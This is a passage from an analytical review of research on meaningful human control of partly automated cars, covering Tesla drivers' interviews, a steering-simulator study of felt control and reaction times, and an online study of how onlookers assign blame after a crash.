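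The participant's feeling of authorship may be accurate, since someone who hears a good argument, thinks it over and changes her mind has made her own decision. But if she would have accepted whatever reasoning the machine offered, and doesn't know this, she has much less control than she feels she has.

### When the feeling is an illusion

The main objection to relying on felt control is that people can feel in control without having control, and a designer can easily produce that feeling. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people feel more agency over a partly automated object when it responds to their action in a way unrelated to the task. If a manufacturer made a robot's light flash whenever its supervisor pressed a key, she might feel more in control of the robot even if it ignored every instruction.

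Defenders of measuring felt control can accept this and still argue that the feeling matters because it affects whether people supervise. When automation fails, operators sometimes cannot work out what has gone wrong or take back control. *Influence of levels of automation on the sense of agency* gives the accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447 as examples, and notes that researchers have proposed a lost sense of agency as one cause. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* adds that designers should balance assistance and agency especially carefully when a human supervisor has to answer for failures.

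The reply is plausible, but these studies do not establish it. Berberian and colleagues left the question of whether a stronger sense of agency improves performance to future research. In real accidents, operators may also lack information or practice, so the effect of their sense of agency is hard to isolate. Some of the health professionals lost the motivation to supervise the deciding agent, but they also could not overrule it, so they may have stopped watching because watching was pointless.

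An experiment could separate the two by giving everyone the same working override and showing the irrelevant flash to only half. If the people who saw the flash caught more of the agent's mistakes, then even an illusory feeling of control would help people supervise. That benefit would depend on the override working, because without one the flash would only keep people watching an agent they couldn't stop.

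## Drivers of partly automated cars and the people who judge them

A partly automated car steers, accelerates and brakes by itself, but the driver must watch the road and take over when the car makes a mistake. Drivers can therefore overrule the car at any time, an ability that the health professionals very much wanted but did not have with the deciding agent. Researchers at Delft University of Technology asked drivers about their control and responsibility, and asked onlookers who is responsible when such a car crashes. Drivers who talked about responsibility accepted it, but many supervised less closely when they trusted the car more. Onlookers recognised that a distracted driver was less able to prevent a crash, yet still held the driver far more responsible than the car or its manufacturer.

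These studies are about safety and blame more than explicit moral choices. None of the cars had to decide whom to save, and nobody asked drivers which moral values their car should follow.

### How Tesla drivers described their cars

Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*, analysed interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta. Drivers mostly described using Autopilot on highways, while FSD Beta also made turns and handled city streets. The interviews appear to come from *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023), which recruited drivers through online Tesla communities, mainly in North America. Suryana and colleagues left out four interviews in German, leaving 99 of the 103.

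Suryana and colleagues looked for evidence of tracking and tracing in what the drivers said. The interviewers did not mention meaningful human control or ask the drivers to rate how much control they felt they had.

To assess tracking, the researchers searched the transcripts for passages about four safety features. They judged whether the feature had worked as Tesla describes it, to represent the manufacturer's expectations, and whether the driver expressed trust or a feeling of safety, to represent the driver's expectations. The table gives examples of the situations drivers described.

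| Feature | Worked as described, driver felt safe | Worked as described, driver did not feel safe | Did not work as described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Braked for a car the driver had not seen | Braked and hesitated in a way other drivers would not expect | Braked for nothing, or missed debris on the road |
| Collision warning | Warned of a car veering in from the side | Warned of a turning car about 200 metres ahead | Sounded whenever the software restarted |
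| Lane keeping | Kept the lane on long trips and busy interstates | Drove too close to parked cars | Stayed in a turning lane and drove straight on |
| Blind-spot monitoring | Showed cars the driver could not see | – | Sunlight blinded a camera |

More than 80 per cent of the passages about lane keeping and blind-spot monitoring were positive on both counts. Passages about emergency braking and collision warnings were more mixed. No driver spoke positively about a feature that had failed.

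Drivers' feelings are a doubtful measure of tracking, though. If Veluwenkamp is right that tracking concerns facts that count in favour of an action, a driver's annoyance at an early warning doesn't show that the car tracked her reasons badly, because the warning may have been justified. The coding also required some difficult judgements. Suryana and colleagues write that lane keeping was "functioning as intended" when the car stayed in the turning lane, but they coded the case as a failure to work as intended.

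Good tracking could also make tracing worse. One driver trusted FSD to keep the car in its lane and said, "I don't pay as close attention to where I am in the lane." Suryana and colleagues count this as good tracking because the feature worked and the driver trusted it. But the driver was also paying less attention to the car's lane position, which he or she is supposed to supervise.

### Accepting responsibility without staying alert

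For tracing, Suryana and colleagues used Tesla's instructions to drivers. These require drivers to keep their hands on the wheel, stay alert, be ready to correct the car and remain responsible for it. The researchers grouped the answers about each requirement and counted how many drivers mentioned each kind of answer:

- **Hands on the wheel:** 39 drivers described keeping both hands on the wheel and 13 only one. Sixteen said it depended on the system they were using.
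- **Alertness:** 17 drivers talked about observing their surroundings and seven about highways, where some paid less attention. For 26, alertness depended on the system.
- **Readiness to correct the car:** 19 drivers mentioned the steering wheel and ten the pedals. For 28, readiness depended on the system.
- **Responsibility:** 19 drivers agreed that they had to maintain control and responsibility.

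Drivers were generally more careful with FSD Beta than with Autopilot, because they trusted Autopilot more. Some rested a hand on the wheel just heavily enough for the sensor to detect it, or jiggled the wheel when a reminder appeared. These drivers clearly knew the rule. Suryana and colleagues call this requirement "knowledge", but the question was about what drivers usually did, so the answers reflect both whether drivers knew the rule and whether they followed it.

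The drivers' acceptance of responsibility may not have been unanimous. Suryana and colleagues kept only answers that at least five drivers gave, so up to four could have rejected responsibility without appearing in the results. The reasons for accepting it also varied. One driver said that the responsibility was "definitely mine", while another expected to lose in court if he blamed Autopilot. That expectation doesn't show that he thought the blame would be fair.

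Suryana and colleagues conclude that Tesla's systems do not fully meet the requirements of meaningful human control, partly because drivers become less ready to intervene as their confidence grows. An earlier analysis of Tesla interviews, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), examined only how tracking relates to perceived safety and trust, so it could not show this conflict between trust and readiness.

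One of the propositions accompanying Suryana's (2026) dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, claims that the only way to keep operators feeling responsible is to make sure they constantly see the situation as potentially hazardous. Such propositions are meant to provoke debate, and the interviews support only part of this one. Perceived danger made drivers more vigilant, but a driver can pay less attention to the road and still expect to take the blame for a crash. Nothing indicates that drivers who relaxed on the highway stopped seeing themselves as responsible.

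The interviews have other weaknesses, most of which Suryana and colleagues acknowledge. Members of online Tesla communities may be unusually enthusiastic or well informed, and people may exaggerate their alertness when asked about it on a video call. The researchers had no recordings of the driving and did not check whether a second coder would classify the answers the same way.

### Felt control at the steering wheel

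Some of the same researchers used a driving simulator to compare what drivers felt with what they did. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 drivers from their university's students and researchers. Each wore a virtual reality headset and drove repeatedly along a rural road, overtaking slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. The car kept a constant speed of 50 km/h, so participants controlled only the steering.

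Participants drove once without automation and then four times with each of two kinds of automated steering, in random order. With *shared control*, the driver and the car turned the wheel together, and each could sense the other's force. With *traded control*, the car steered until the driver applied more than a small force. It then stopped steering completely and gradually resumed about a second after the driver relaxed.

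On every automated drive, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. The researchers had told participants that the system might cause collisions and that they needed to intervene when it behaved unsafely.

After each drive, participants rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle" and one about feeling responsible for the driving task. They rated their control higher with shared control than with traded control. George and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory because they had made no prediction about it, and they show the average ratings only in a graph. Responsibility ratings were fairly high for both and did not differ significantly.

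Participants also reacted faster with shared control, by 1.33 standard deviations, and kept a safer time gap from the motorcyclist. Some of the difference in reaction time may come from how George and colleagues measured it. With traded control, they recorded a reaction when the driver took the wheel from the car, but with shared control they recorded one when the driver and the car began to push against each other.

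The researchers had expected people who reacted faster to feel more in control. Instead, slower reactions went with higher ratings of control (slope 0.24, p = 0.014). This was one of 15 relationships they tested between ratings and behaviour, so it could easily be a chance result. If it is real, it would be a serious problem for using felt control as a measure of safety.

George and colleagues consider whether people who felt in control became complacent and reacted late. They think not, because shared control had both higher ratings and faster reactions than the other kind of steering. But their statistical model had already adjusted for the kind of steering, so drivers could still have become complacent on the drives where they felt most in control, whichever kind they were using. George and colleagues also suggest another explanation, that drivers who react late may feel they are doing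 more because they have to make larger corrections.

### Why drivers felt in or out of control

At the end, participants said they had felt in control when they could always reach the wheel and easily override the car. They had felt less in control when the car pushed against them, when they had to readjust after an abrupt takeover, and when they had to watch the car constantly. One mentioned having no influence over the speed.

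Dangerous situations and distrust of the car also made people feel more responsible. Dull stretches of road, taking their hands off the wheel and being forced into a movement made them feel less responsible. One participant felt only partly responsible because the car could have completed the manoeuvre without help.

Two people coded these answers and agreed on 38 of 57 factors (67 per cent). Cohen's kappa was −0.20, but this is misleading because both coders marked most factors as present. George and colleagues prefer Gwet's AC1, which was 0.54. The coders settled their disagreements by discussion and ended up with 47 factors.

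Participants also rated whether the car had understood their intentions. The less their steering conflicted with the car's, the higher they rated its understanding (slope −0.34, p = 0.001), and this result would remain significant after a strict correction for 15 tests. Yet the car followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, and it had no information about anyone's intentions. George and colleagues infer that designers could make drivers feel understood just by tuning the steering.

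That makes the rating a poor measure of tracking. A car might happen to go where the driver wants but not change course if she had a good reason to. The override did let her push the car off its path, so the car responded to her in that respect, but she had to notice the motorcyclist herself.

### How onlookers judged a crash

Onlookers don't directly experience how much control a driver has, and they usually hear about her only after something has gone wrong. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018) suggested, partly from the public discussion of a Tesla crash, that people may blame humans more than their machine partners. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested whether onlookers blame a driver less when they think she was less able to prevent the crash.

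They recruited 250 people with driving licences online and excluded 12 who failed attention checks. Each participant read one of five stories about a driver called Robyn. Her car has driven well for a long time when it meets an unfamiliar situation and asks her to take over immediately. She fails to do so, and the car crashes. The stories differ in what she was doing beforehand:

1. She was paying full attention.
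2. She was looking for a podcast for a few seconds.
3. Her mind had wandered to dinner for a few seconds.
4. She was reading news articles for a few minutes.
5. She was daydreaming about her holidays.

The fifth story was supposed to describe a long distraction, but the published summary gives its length as "a few seconds". If participants read that phrase, the comparison between short and long distractions was weaker than intended.

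Participants rated from 0 to 100 how aware Robyn was of the situation and whether she could take control successfully. They then rated how responsible Robyn, the car and the manufacturer each were for the accident. Beckers and colleagues report the coefficients of a statistical model rather than the average ratings. The model codes an attentive driver as −1 and a distracted driver as ½, so the difference between them is 1.5 times the coefficient:

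- **Awareness** was 1.5 × 30.9 ≈ 46 points lower for a distracted driver.
- **Ability to take control** was 1.5 × 9.1 ≈ 14 points lower directly, plus 0.45 × 46 ≈ 21 points because of her lower awareness, which makes about 35 points in total.
- **Responsibility** was 1.5 × 10.2 ≈ 15 points *higher*, for the same awareness and ability. This estimate is imprecise, and its 99 per cent confidence interval only just excludes zero.

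By the model's estimates, participants rated the car about 65 points less responsible than the driver and the manufacturer about 56 points less. Neither gap changed detectably when Robyn was distracted and less able to act, so participants did not shift responsibility to the car or the manufacturer.

Ratings of the driver's ability had no detectable effect on how responsible participants held the driver. Any effect was probably small. Even at the upper end of the confidence interval, a driver rated 35 points lower in ability would be rated only about eight points less responsible. Participants also held Robyn about equally responsible whether she had chosen the distraction or her mind had wandered. Beckers and colleagues are unsure whether people took this difference into account, since they gave similar reasons in both cases.

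The design makes it hard to isolate the effect of ability. Robyn is less able to take over in these stories because she is distracted, and participants may see distraction as her fault. A fairer test would reduce her ability in a way nobody could blame her for, such as giving her less time to react.

### The reasons onlookers gave

Participants also explained their ratings in 238 comments. Two researchers coded the comments without knowing the ratings, and settled on the final codes in discussion with the first three authors.

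Most arguments counted against the driver. Participants said she was supposed to supervise the car and should not have become distracted. Some pointed out that she had chosen to buy or drive such a car, and others that the manual told her what to do. The few who mentioned that people are easily distracted and slow to react held her less responsible, as did those who criticised the manufacturer or the car's design. People who argued that a car is only a machine tended to hold both the driver and the manufacturer less responsible.

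Few participants had much experience supervising such a car. Of the 250 recruited, 137 never drove a partly automated vehicle and 64 rarely did. Beckers and colleagues did not tell participants about research on how automation affects attention, and they leave open whether that information would change people's judgements.

### Is it a mistake to blame the driver?

Beckers and colleagues think people are mistaken, because a person's responsibility should not exceed her ability to control the outcome at the time. Long periods of supervision reduce that ability, and even highly trained pilots find it difficult to supervise an autopilot for long. A driver's mind can wander without her choosing or noticing it. The car then gives her control when she is least able to use it, so its design is partly to blame for her failure.

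This mistake could influence the law through public opinion, and a manufacturer that expects drivers to take the blame has less reason to build a car that people can realistically supervise.

The opposing view is that people can be responsible for what they cannot prevent if they put themselves in that position. A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he was sober when he decided to drink and drive. Robyn similarly chose to use the automation and to read the news when she should have been watching the road. Tesla warned FSD Beta users that the system "may do the wrong thing at the worst time", so those users could foresee that it might fail. Many of the participants' reasons fit this view because they concern what the driver took on before the crash.

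Whether the argument works depends on what the driver could foresee. She may know that the car can fail without knowing that supervising it will make her worse at responding. Several of the Tesla drivers believed that automation made them *more* attentive, because they could look further ahead and check their mirrors more often. If they were wrong, they did not knowingly take the risk that the argument attributes to them. The comparison with drunk driving is also weaker when the driver has only switched on a legal feature and then started daydreaming.

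The argument from earlier choices applies to manufacturers too. A company chooses to sell a car that needs constant supervision, and it is much better placed than its customers to know that people supervise badly. If earlier choices justify holding Robyn responsible, they should also justify a high responsibility rating for the manufacturer, but participants rated it far below her. The argument can therefore justify blaming a driver who read the news for several minutes, but not placing nearly all the responsibility on her.

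The wording of the questions is another reason to be careful about calling the participants' judgement a mistake. Beckers and colleagues deliberately asked about responsibility in a broad sense, which could be legal, causal or moral, or could come with the driver's role. Someone might rate Robyn 90 because supervising the car was her job, without thinking she deserves much blame. Beckers and colleagues also compare responsibility and ability as if 60 points on one scale should correspond to 60 on the other, but nothing in the questions gives the two scales a common unit. Their results do show that onlookers saw a large drop in the driver's ability and did not treat it as an excuse, but not that onlookers blamed someone they thought could not have avoided the crash.

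### Drivers and onlookers compared

Drivers and onlookers disagree less about responsibility than one might expect. The simulator participants rated their responsibility fairly high with both kinds of steering, and the Tesla drivers who discussed responsibility accepted it. But both groups had learned in advance that they would have to supervise the car. George and colleagues worry that people may accept responsibility simply because someone has told them they have it, even if the system makes it hard to fulfill.

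Drivers and onlookers differ more on control. Drivers judged their control by details such as how hard the wheel pushed back and how abruptly the car handed over control. Onlookers seem to pay more attention to whether the driver had any way to take over. Beckers and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people shifted responsibility to the car or its manufacturer if the driver couldn't override the car, much as the drone overseers felt less responsible when they had only one option. When Robyn has a steering wheel, being less able to use it in time only slightly affects how responsible onlookers think she is.

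These comparisons are rough because the questions differed. The simulator participants rated their responsibility for "the driving task", which is usually easier to accept than responsibility for an accident. The Tesla drivers were mostly discussing hypothetical crashes. After a real crash, drivers might emphasise how little time they had, while onlookers who already know the outcome might find the danger more obvious than it was.

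Researchers could compare drivers' judgments with those of onlookers by showing the onlookers recordings of simulator drives. Both groups would rate the same near misses and collisions for control, ability to intervene and blame. Giving half of the onlookers a turn in the simulator first would show whether people judge drivers more leniently once they have tried to supervise a partly automated car.
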